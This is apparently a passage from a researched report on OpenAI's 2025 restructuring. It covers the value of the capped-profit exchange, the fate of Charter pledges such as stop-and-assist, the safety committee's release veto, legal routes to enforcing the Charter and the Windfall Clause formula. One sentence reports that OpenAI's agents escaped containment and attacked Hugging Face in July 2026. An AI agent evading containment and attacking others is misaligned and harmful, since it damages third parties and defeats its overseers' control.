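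The main disagreement is over how likely OpenAI was to become extraordinarily large. In the model with fixed caps, the old claims are worth more than the new stake once the company's value passes about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation above $1.2 trillion with private investors in 2026. Adding the $2 trillion of new capped claims would raise the threshold to nearly $4 trillion. If the caps rose 20% a year and there were no new investors, the company would have to be worth about $22 trillion in 2040, or 44 times its 2025 value, before the old claims were worth more.

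Whether the exchange favoured the nonprofit still depends on the chance of very large growth. Suppose OpenAI would grow either 10-fold or 100-fold by 2040. Under rising caps, the new terms would leave the nonprofit about $1.2 trillion better off in the first case and $19 trillion worse off in the second. The old claims would therefore be worth more on average if the chance of 100-fold growth were above about 6%. Someone who took OpenAI's 2019 forecasts of AGI profits seriously would probably put the chance higher than that, while someone who expected competition to erode those profits might put it close to zero.

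Average payoffs may also be the wrong measure. A dollar might do more good before AGI, when few people are paying for safety research, than in a vastly richer world afterward. But a windfall on that scale might arrive alongside mass unemployment, when the public would most need a share of it, and the old claims were far better insurance against that.

Not For Private Gain also warned that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation's directors also oversee OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. If the warrant depends only on the share price in October 2040, an early rise earns nothing by itself, and a safety disaster before then could wipe out the gain. But growth delayed beyond that date would not count. The residual claim had no deadline, so the nonprofit could have supported a slower approach without losing its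 right to the profits.

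## What the 2024–2025 restructuring left of OpenAI's pledges

The profit cap was a term of OpenAI's agreements with its investors, and OpenAI ended it by giving them ordinary stock. OpenAI had made its other pledges in the Charter, the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation (the founding document a company files with its state), the operating agreement of its for-profit arm and resolutions of its board. When the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, OpenAI gave some of these pledges stronger legal force, left others where they were and let a few lapse.

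### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 closing

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI's board announced a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary stock. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the company without controlling it. OpenAI named its mission as the PBC's public benefit but did not mention the Charter, so the stop-and-assist pledge would have stayed with a charity that no longer built AI.

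OpenAI reversed the main part of this plan on 5 May 2025. After talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control and that the PBC would have the same mission. The announcement still did not mention the Charter. In a letter that month, Not For Private Gain listed the fate of the stop-and-assist pledge as "unknown". On 15 May, OpenAI (2025) cited the Charter in a letter to California's attorney general, but only for the definition of AGI.

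The attorneys general had influence because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on 27 October. Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI closed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions across the two documents.

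### The Charter and the certificate of incorporation

A promise by the PBC is strongest in its certificate of incorporation, which the PBC's directors must follow. OpenAI wrote its mission and a rule about safety decisions into the certificate. According to Not For Private Gain, which examined the certificate, the stop-and-assist pledge is not in it and would have to be to bind the PBC legally.

The Charter appears instead in OpenAI's agreements with the two states. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General that the PBC would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware announced more directly that the PBC would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain quotes a Financial Times article in which a lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

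Until October 2025 the Charter was a voluntary public statement by OpenAI. Two state governments now have agreements that refer to it, which gives the stop-and-assist pledge some backing. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had "re-committed" itself to the pledge.

However, OpenAI can meet a duty to publish the Charter by leaving a web page online, and Not For Private Gain rated it compliant in September 2026 on that basis. A duty to use the Charter's principles is more demanding, because OpenAI could breach it by its conduct. But those principles conflict in places. OpenAI wrote under "Technical leadership" that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so a board that refused to stand aside for a rival could claim to be following the Charter. That defence would be weak, because the stop-and-assist pledge is a specific exception to a general aim.

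Neither attorney general announced a procedure for amending the Charter, and amending it is not among the listed actions that require the OpenAI Foundation's approval or notice to California. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or its governance guidelines, to merge, or to sell material assets. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the mission or in control of the company.

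California's agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's web address. OpenAI could delete the pledge and still comply if that phrase means whatever the company posts there, but not if it means the text that was online in October 2025. Ending the agreement requires both parties' written consent. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", and its attorney general could argue that deleting the pledge is one.

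### "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. When OpenAI wrote in 2018 that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, it was a charity with no investors, so the sentence came close to describing its legal position. After OpenAI took on investors in 2019, the operating agreement of its for-profit arm still put the charitable mission above everything else, according to Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter.

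OpenAI treated this priority as a real constraint. In its December 2024 announcement, it said it wanted to restructure partly because the old structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

Since October 2025, the duty has depended on which board is acting. The Foundation's directors still owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. The PBC's directors must balance the mission with the interests of stockholders and others the company affects, except on "safety and security issues", where they may consider only the mission. The Charter's sentence therefore remains accurate for the Foundation, but it describes only part of the PBC's work.

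Not For Private Gain regretted that the exception for "safety and security" did not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. By September 2026, OpenAI had not published its interpretation of that phrase.

If the exception covers the decision to stand aside for a rival, the stop-and-assist pledge is much stronger than its absence from the certificate suggests. The PBC's directors would have to ignore stockholders' losses and consider only whether helping the rival would make it more likely that AGI benefits everyone. The pledge's place under "Long-term safety" in the Charter supports this reading. But if the decision is a matter of business strategy, the directors could weigh the mission against losses of tens of billions of dollars a year. The exception applies to safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue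 that a competitor's progress is not one.

The two boards also have almost the same members. In June 2026 every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI agreed to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. By early September 2026 it had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

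OpenAI also promised in the Charter to "minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders. A majority of the PBC's directors must now be independent, but the PBC's board itself decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgement.

### Who could carry out the stop-and-assist pledge now

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board controlled the management of the for-profit arm. It could have ordered the company to stop competing with a rival, although Microsoft's contractual rights might have prevented a merger. The PBC's board now runs the business, so it would have to decide whether to stop competing.

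The Foundation can veto a merger or a major sale, but a veto cannot make the PBC help anyone. To do that, the Foundation would have to replace the PBC's directors with people willing to act, which it can do at any time. Stockholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They would struggle to dismiss directors if the Foundation objected. If the vote counts all the stock, holders of about 90% of the shares outside the Foundation's original 26% stake would have to support the dismissal, or about 85% if the stake were 22%.

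In theory, the Foundation could also help a rival with resources from the PBC. The PBC must give it research, intellectual property, models and staff free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. But the California agreement requires any sharing of research and intellectual property to preserve their value, and giving them to a competitor would probably reduce it.

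OpenAI did abandon a related promise. Altman told the US Senate in written testimony in May 2023 that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". As long as Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity. The October 2025 licence terms removed that option. The Foundation kept its powers over safety decisions and the choice of directors, but it has no separate right to decide what happens to AGI. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss".

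### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee kept its power to stop a model's release. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a September 2024 written resolution that OpenAI has not published. The committee remains part of the Foundation, but the PBC develops and sells the models, so OpenAI agreed that the two would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must send California the contract and any important amendments, and warn the state before materially changing the committee's authority.

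Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. He overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although the board could not make that decision last, which supports his wider point.

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance. The testimony shows that the committee uses its power, but not whether it would do so when a delay would cost OpenAI a lot. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost.

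Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff. It is also unclear whether OpenAI told them about earlier failures to contain its agents before those agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The committee could carry out part of the stop-and-assist pledge by refusing to approve new models, since a company that cannot release models soon stops competing. But the committee's power is meant to reduce the risks of OpenAI's own systems, and it cannot order the company to assist a rival.

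### The mission and the word "safely"

Of OpenAI's pledges, its mission had the most legal protection after the restructuring. OpenAI agreed with California to keep the mission in the nonprofit's certificate unchanged and to give the PBC an identical one. The OpenAI Foundation states the mission as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

The mission alone does not commit OpenAI to assisting anyone, because a company could pursue it either by winning the race or by helping someone else win. OpenAI allowed for both in the Charter, writing that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Not For Private Gain observed that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, which makes the pledge to assist look like a departure from the mission instead of one way of achieving it.

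The mission statement that attracted the most attention in 2026 was in OpenAI's tax returns. US charities describe their mission on a return each year, and the Internal Revenue Service makes these returns public. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and found six versions of the statement.

In its first tax return, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2018 it removed a passage about openly sharing its plans. In 2021 it changed its goal from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself, and in 2022 it added "safely", making its mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". In the return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI cut the mission statement to a single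 sentence that mentions neither safety nor freedom from financial pressure.

Among OpenAI's tax returns, only those for 2022 and 2023 used the word "safely", although every return before the 2024 one mentioned "safe" AI technology in some form. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) incorrectly reported that "safely" had appeared in all the earlier returns.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University who noticed the deletion, argued that it showed OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He expected it to be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it. Willison noted that the mission statement has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

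There are good reasons to give the deletion less weight. The new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI replaced older wording with wording it had used publicly for years. The organisation's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's attorney general described that purpose as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The rule that PBC directors may consider only the mission on safety issues also gives safety more legal force than the word "safely" on a tax return.

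The loss of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is harder to dismiss, because the directors of OpenAI's business must now take stockholders' returns into account on most matters.

### "Our principles" and the 2018 Charter

On 26 April 2026, six months after the restructuring, Altman published *Our principles*. The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He left out the Charter's primary duty to humanity, its promise to minimise conflicts of interest and its stop-and-assist pledge.

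The nearest replacement for the Charter's pledge is Altman's expectation that OpenAI would collaborate with governments and other AGI developers. Under "resilience", he wrote that they would need to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could involve a pause, which the Charter's pledge also requires, but Altman made no commitment and gave no trigger. The collaboration would also be meant to let OpenAI continue its work safely, whereas the Charter requires it to stop competing.

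Commentators saw a change in outlook as well as wording. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasted the Charter's focus on long-term risks with the new text's attention to power, prosperity and present-day criticism of AI companies. Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) linked the shift to a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. The stop-and-assist pledge fits poorly with that idea because it would back one leading project.

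OpenAI has not publicly explained whether the Charter or its five new principles govern. In June 2026 it still introduced the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", while its public policy agenda relied on the five new principles. In early September its policy page again used the new principles to describe how OpenAI builds AI. Neither the agenda nor the policy page mentioned the Charter. Not For Private Gain reported that the Charter and its pledge were still online that month, and that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regarded the obligation. OpenAI's 30 November statement on keeping people in control of AI mentioned neither the Charter nor the new principles.

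Both texts could apply, with the Charter governing how the PBC pursues its mission and the 2026 principles guiding its daily decisions. Altman calls the newer ones "operating principles", which gives this reading some support. But the Charter also contains operating commitments, and the 2026 text does not mention OpenAI's promise to stand aside for another project.

OpenAI may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Announcing that the 2026 principles had replaced the Charter would contradict what it told Delaware about how the PBC would carry out its mission, while confirming the pledge would raise the question of whether Anthropic had already triggered it. But Altman promised to be transparent about such changes, and OpenAI fell short of that promise by publishing a second set of principles without explaining what had become of the first.

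OpenAI agreed to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The first, due around the end of October 2026, could settle whether the pledge still stands. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use that report to confirm the pledge and describe any preparations for carrying it out.

The other is the prospectus for OpenAI's stock market listing. According to Sacra, an investment research site, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026, so it is not publicly known whether the draft describes the pledge. A US company must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and it must disclose material risks. If the pledge is a binding promise to stop competing with a rival, it would be a material risk, and OpenAI would have to describe it or be ready to defend leaving it out. OpenAI would also normally have to attach its certificate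 of incorporation and its most important contracts, which might include the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right.

### The status of each pledge

| Pledge | Where OpenAI made it | Where it stands since the restructuring | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-assist pledge | Charter | Still in the Charter, which OpenAI's agreements with both states cover; absent from the PBC's certificate and the 2026 principles | Unclear |
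| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | Charter; the for-profit arm's operating agreement put the mission first | Foundation directors still owe it; PBC directors put the mission first only on safety and security issues | Weakened |
| Minimising conflicts of interest | Charter | Still in the Charter; the PBC's board judges its own directors' independence | Unclear |
| Mission that AGI benefits all of humanity | Nonprofit's certificate of incorporation | Certificates of both the Foundation and the PBC | Kept |
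| Safety committee's power to halt releases | Board resolution of September 2024 | The same resolution, the California agreement and an unpublished contract with the PBC | Kept, but moved partly to a contract |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Altman's 2023 Senate testimony; Microsoft's licence excluded AGI | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Profit cap | Agreements with investors | Ordinary stock and a warrant for the Foundation | Dropped |
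| AGI clause | Contract with Microsoft | Payments and exclusivity no longer depend on AGI | Dropped in April 2026, apart from a possible remnant on research access |
| "Safely" in the mission statement | Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | Absent from the return for 2024 | Dropped |

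## Whether anyone can enforce the Charter

OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles on a website. In American law, a company's charter usually means its certificate of incorporation, which directors must obey. Nobody outside OpenAI signed OpenAI's Charter or gave anything in exchange for it, and a promise like that normally has no legal force by itself. Apart from OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware, the Charter matters in court only if a plaintiff can tie it to some other legal duty.

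| Route | Who may sue | What they must show | What a court could order | OpenAI's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or promissory estoppel | A donor, employee or partner who received the promise | An agreement, or a clear promise they reasonably relied on at a cost | Usually money | The Charter is a general policy and promises nothing to any particular person |
| Charitable trust | Attorneys general, the charity's own directors and, in some courts, donors | Someone gave money for a specific purpose and OpenAI used it for another | Return of assets, an injunction, removal of directors | Donors gave to OpenAI's general purposes |
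| Directors' duties in the nonprofit | Attorneys general and current directors | Directors were disloyal or abandoned the mission | An injunction, removal of directors | Building AGI itself serves the mission |
| Directors' duties in the PBC | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Directors failed to balance the mission with other interests | Usually an injunction or declaration | The law leaves the balance to the board |
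| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, customers who lost money | A misleading statement that affected customers' decisions | Refunds, penalties, an order to stop making the statement | OpenAI meant the promise when it made it |

### Contract and reliance

The fullest attempt to turn OpenAI's early promises into a contract came from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and sued it in August 2024. He argued that his emails with OpenAI's leaders from 2015 to 2019 formed an express contract. The federal judge's ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), rejected that argument but let him pursue a claim for breach of an implied contract, which is shown by conduct rather than stated in words. Musk later had to choose between that claim and one for unjust enrichment,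 which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. He chose unjust enrichment, so the trial did not test the contract theory.

Musk had personal written assurances. Someone who had only read the Charter would have a weaker contract claim, because OpenAI addressed it to the whole world. That person might turn to promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding because someone relied on it, even if they gave nothing in return. In California, the promise must be clear, the reliance must be reasonable and foreseeable, and the person must have lost something by relying on it.

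Employees are the people most likely to have relied on the Charter. In April 2025 twelve former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief supporting Musk (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). They had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, some as research and policy leads. The Decoder reported that they described its nonprofit structure as a critical condition of their involvement. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would contradict the Charter. They also argued that it would breach the trust of employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of those commitments (MLex, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*, 2025).

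OpenAI also used the Charter to manage its staff. In 2020 Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI, in its pay scale, expected junior employees to understand and internalise the Charter, and the most senior employees to uphold it and hold colleagues to it. An employee could cite this as evidence that the Charter was one of the terms of the job.

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, submitted a declaration doubting that OpenAI was sincere about the Charter, and Goldman reports that the filing called it a facade. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain in place. The allegation would help a claim of deception but could hurt a claim of reliance, because an employee who recognized early on that the Charter was insincere could not say they had relied on it. The best plaintiff would be someone who turned down another job because of the Charter and only later concluded that OpenAI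 did not mean it.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide. She did not rule on whether the assertions were true, and the former employees could still make them as witnesses or as plaintiffs in their own case.

Such a case would face two serious obstacles. First, OpenAI could argue that it may withdraw the Charter. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed a telephone company to end a published job-security policy of indefinite length, provided it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits employees had already earned. Second, the employees would have to prove a loss, which may be hard because many of them own OpenAI stock that has risen greatly in value. Even if they won, a court would probably award them money rather than order OpenAI to keep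 its promises to humanity.

### Who can sue over charitable money

A donor creates a charitable trust by giving property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates such a trust, even though the hospital already does medical research, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not.

Attorneys general usually enforce charitable trusts, and in California they were once the only ones who could. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's Supreme Court let trustees and others with a "special interest" sue too, partly because attorneys general cannot pursue every case. In 2005 a California appeals court allowed a donor to sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded and the university had failed to fill properly.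 The third edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow, includes donors among those who can sue to enforce a charitable trust, though the second edition excluded them.

OpenAI argued that California had not adopted this change. It also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in his money by donating through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. The managers of these funds legally own the money and take the donor's advice on where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, rejected both arguments and ruled that Musk could sue. She applied California law even though OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, because OpenAI had gathered its charitable assets in California and operated there.

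Her ruling is the most useful precedent so far for private enforcement of OpenAI's promises, but other courts need not follow a trial judge's decision. It also helps only donors. The advocacy group Encode (2024) told the court that OpenAI's board had made "binding commitments to the public" to ensure that its technology was safe and beneficial. Members of the public have no right to sue over a charitable trust, so Encode could make that argument only in a brief supporting someone else's case.

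An attorney general needs no such special interest and, in California, has ten years to sue over charitable assets, while Musk had three. But an attorney general can choose not to act. Musk tried to bring California's attorney general into the case as a plaintiff and, when he got no response, named him as a defendant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). California and Delaware instead negotiated conditions with OpenAI and accepted the restructuring, so they are unlikely to ask a court to undo it.

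### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk mainly claimed that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and used them to build a business. In March 2025 the judge agreed that using public money to fund a conversion like OpenAI's causes irreparable harm, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). But she refused to block the conversion because it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. Courthouse News noted that there was no contract or gift document setting out conditions, only emails.

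The founders' emails supported Musk on some points. The founders had agreed that a foundation would own the technology and that the technology should serve the whole world. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. Brockman gave similar assurances. But in private notes that November, Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers found this enough evidence of possible deception to send the case to trial.

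Musk said he gave to OpenAI on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source (free for anyone to use). OpenAI said he attached no conditions. It disclosed no agreement with him in its 2016 application for tax exemption, and it told Microsoft in their contracts that the deals would not breach any obligation to a third party.

The stop-and-assist pledge was not one of Musk's conditions. Most of his money arrived before OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, two months after he left the board. He kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020, spending just under $10 million on them after he left. In principle he could have argued that he made those payments because of the Charter, but his case relied on the earlier promises. A donor who wanted to enforce the Charter would be in a stronger position with a written gift agreement that required OpenAI to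 follow it.

Days before the trial, the judge allowed Musk to drop his two fraud claims, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). This left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

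On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not consider Microsoft's role, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

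Musk sued in August 2024, and the trust claim had a three-year limit, so it was timely only if he neither knew nor had reason to know of the alleged breach before August 2021. The cutoff for unjust enrichment was August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he did not understand the full extent of the change until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI had not told him, for example, that it had moved almost all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, or that investors would receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remaining profits.

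There was strong evidence that Musk could have sued earlier. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of July 2026, press reports still described that appeal as planned. An appeal that Musk's company xAI filed that month was in a separate trade-secrets case, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk may struggle to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings about what someone knew and when. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought time limits were usually too clear a rule to support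 an appeal. Even if Musk won, the case would probably go to another trial about founding promises, which might never address the Charter.

### Directors' duties

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former board member, also tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. The judge ruled that they had no right to do so. Both had left the nonprofit, Musk in 2018 and Zilis in 2023. California law does, however, let a charity's current directors sue over its charitable assets. A director of the OpenAI Foundation who thought the board was ignoring the Charter could therefore try to sue, but would be challenging decisions that fellow directors had made or accepted.

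Delaware law lets the PBC's stockholders sue directors who fail to balance the mission with other interests, but only if those suing together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. If the PBC lists on a stock exchange, the threshold will fall to 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so a small group of charities or former employees could afford enough stock to sue.

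Stockholders who sued would still have a hard time winning. Under the business judgment rule, US courts defer to directors' informed, disinterested decisions, and Delaware gives similar protection to a PBC board when it balances competing interests. As Ebrahim pointed out, the board decides how to weigh them. The Charter is not in the PBC's certificate, so stockholders would have to argue that ignoring it meant ignoring the mission. OpenAI's directors could answer that staying ahead of competitors is the best way to make AGI benefit everyone. People who are not stockholders could not sue at all, since PBC directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they stand to benefit from the company's mission.

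Stockholders might also sue if OpenAI kept the pledge. If it stopped competing and helped Anthropic, investors would lose money and could accuse the directors of giving away the company's assets. The directors would have a good defence, because the law lets them consider the mission, and on safety issues OpenAI's certificate requires them to consider only the mission. PBC law therefore protects directors who keep the pledge more effectively than it forces reluctant ones to keep it.

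### Deceptive statements

Consumer-protection law does not require a contract. The FTC can act against companies for statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Only the FTC can enforce that federal rule, but similar California laws also let customers sue if they lost money because of the statement.

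A public statement of values can fall under these laws. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike could face a false-advertising suit over letters and press releases defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. In 2004, however, California voters limited private suits to plaintiffs who had lost money or property, and the activist who sued Nike had not claimed such a loss.

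Musk's false-advertising claim failed because he had not relied on OpenAI's public statements. By his own account, he agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before it published the promises he cited, and he had helped write them. Gonzalez Rogers noted that he would need to identify statements he had not helped write. Someone suing over the Charter could easily meet that requirement, but would still have to show that they paid for ChatGPT because of the Charter, which few subscribers are likely to have read.

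The pledge is also a promise about the future, so breaking it would not by itself show that OpenAI had lied. A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, or that it kept publishing the pledge after it no longer meant to keep it. Brockman's notes were powerful evidence because they recorded his doubts about the nonprofit while he was reassuring Musk. No similar document about the stop-and-assist pledge appears in the January 2026 ruling.

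OpenAI's introduction to the Charter is easier to challenge. It describes the Charter as setting out "the principles we use", which is a claim about the present. If internal records showed that OpenAI's leaders had dropped one of those principles, that claim would be misleading. But a court could just order OpenAI to stop making it. OpenAI would then delete the pledge, and the public would lose the promise the lawsuit was meant to protect.

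### Why the stop-and-assist pledge is the hardest part to enforce

A promise to remain a nonprofit is fairly easy to test, because a court can look at who controls the company. To enforce the stop-and-assist pledge, a judge would have to decide whether a rival was "value-aligned", whether it was close to AGI and what kind of help OpenAI owed. California courts will not order a party to perform a contract if the terms are too uncertain to establish exactly what that party must do. A court that ordered OpenAI to assist a rival would also have to supervise the work for a long time, and the order would force two competitors into an arrangement that might break antitrust law.

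OpenAI also left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so at most it promised to negotiate. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins* (2002), a California appeals court ruled that a company can be liable for breaking a contract to negotiate, but only for what the other side spent in reliance on it, not for the value of the final deal. Delaware's Supreme Court did allow compensation for the lost deal in *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), a dispute over a smallpox drug, because one company had negotiated in bad faith and the two would otherwise have reached agreement. But those companies had already written down the main terms of a licence, while OpenAI and its possible rivals have written down no terms.

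The third difficulty is that OpenAI made the promise for the benefit of a rival it could not yet identify. Anthropic, now the most likely candidate, did not exist until 2021. A public offer can become a contract when a stranger meets its terms, as when someone finds a lost dog and claims the reward. But OpenAI did not ask rivals to do anything in return for its help, and they were already trying to build AGI. A rival could argue that it had relied on the pledge if, for example, it had spent more time on safety testing because it expected OpenAI to step aside, but it would need records showing that this expectation had affected its plans.

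The time limits that defeated Musk would also cause problems here. OpenAI would break the pledge by carrying on as usual, so the breach would have no obvious date. If a rival sued early, OpenAI would argue that the rival was not yet close to AGI. If the rival waited until its lead was beyond doubt, OpenAI could argue that the time to sue had run out.

A rival in that position may not want to sue. It would have to reveal its most secret research in court to prove how close it was to AGI, and it would be asking for help from the competitor it was about to beat.

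## Setting a windfall trigger as a share of world output

A judge enforcing the stop-and-assist pledge would have to decide how close a rival was to AGI. The Windfall Clause avoids that question because its trigger compares two published numbers, a firm's annual profits and gross world product (GWP). In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without "economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI, which requires someone to decide what counts as a breakthrough. Their 2020 report added an indicative threshold of 1% of GWP.

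Whether a company's profits exceed a set share of world output is easier to certify than whether it has built AGI, but those profits need not come from AI. An oil company could cross the threshold, while a firm that built AGI and sold it at cost would not.

### The windfall function

O'Keefe and colleagues offered their windfall function as a "proof of concept", not a firm proposal. A signatory takes its worldwide profits before tax, including those of its subsidiaries, and donates a different share of each bracket:

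| Profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in that bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Let s be the firm's profits divided by GWP, and w its payment divided by GWP. Then:

w = 0.01 × max(0, s − 0.1%) + 0.19 × max(0, s − 1%) + 0.30 × max(0, s − 10%)

The term max(0, s − 1%) equals s − 1% when s is above 1% and zero otherwise. Each multiplier is the increase from one rate to the next, so 0.19 is the rise from 1% to 20%.

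The 2020 report gives two examples. In the first, a firm's profits equal 2% of gross world product (GWP). It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of profits above that. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits. In the second, a firm earns $5 trillion when GWP is $268 trillion, the case that O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues used to estimate the cost of signing. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion.

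The share of total profits that a firm gives away rises much more slowly than the bracket rates. With GWP at $126.3 trillion, the 2026 projection discussed below, the function gives these results:

| Profits as a share of GWP | Profits | Payment | Payment as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $631 billion | $5 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1.26 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
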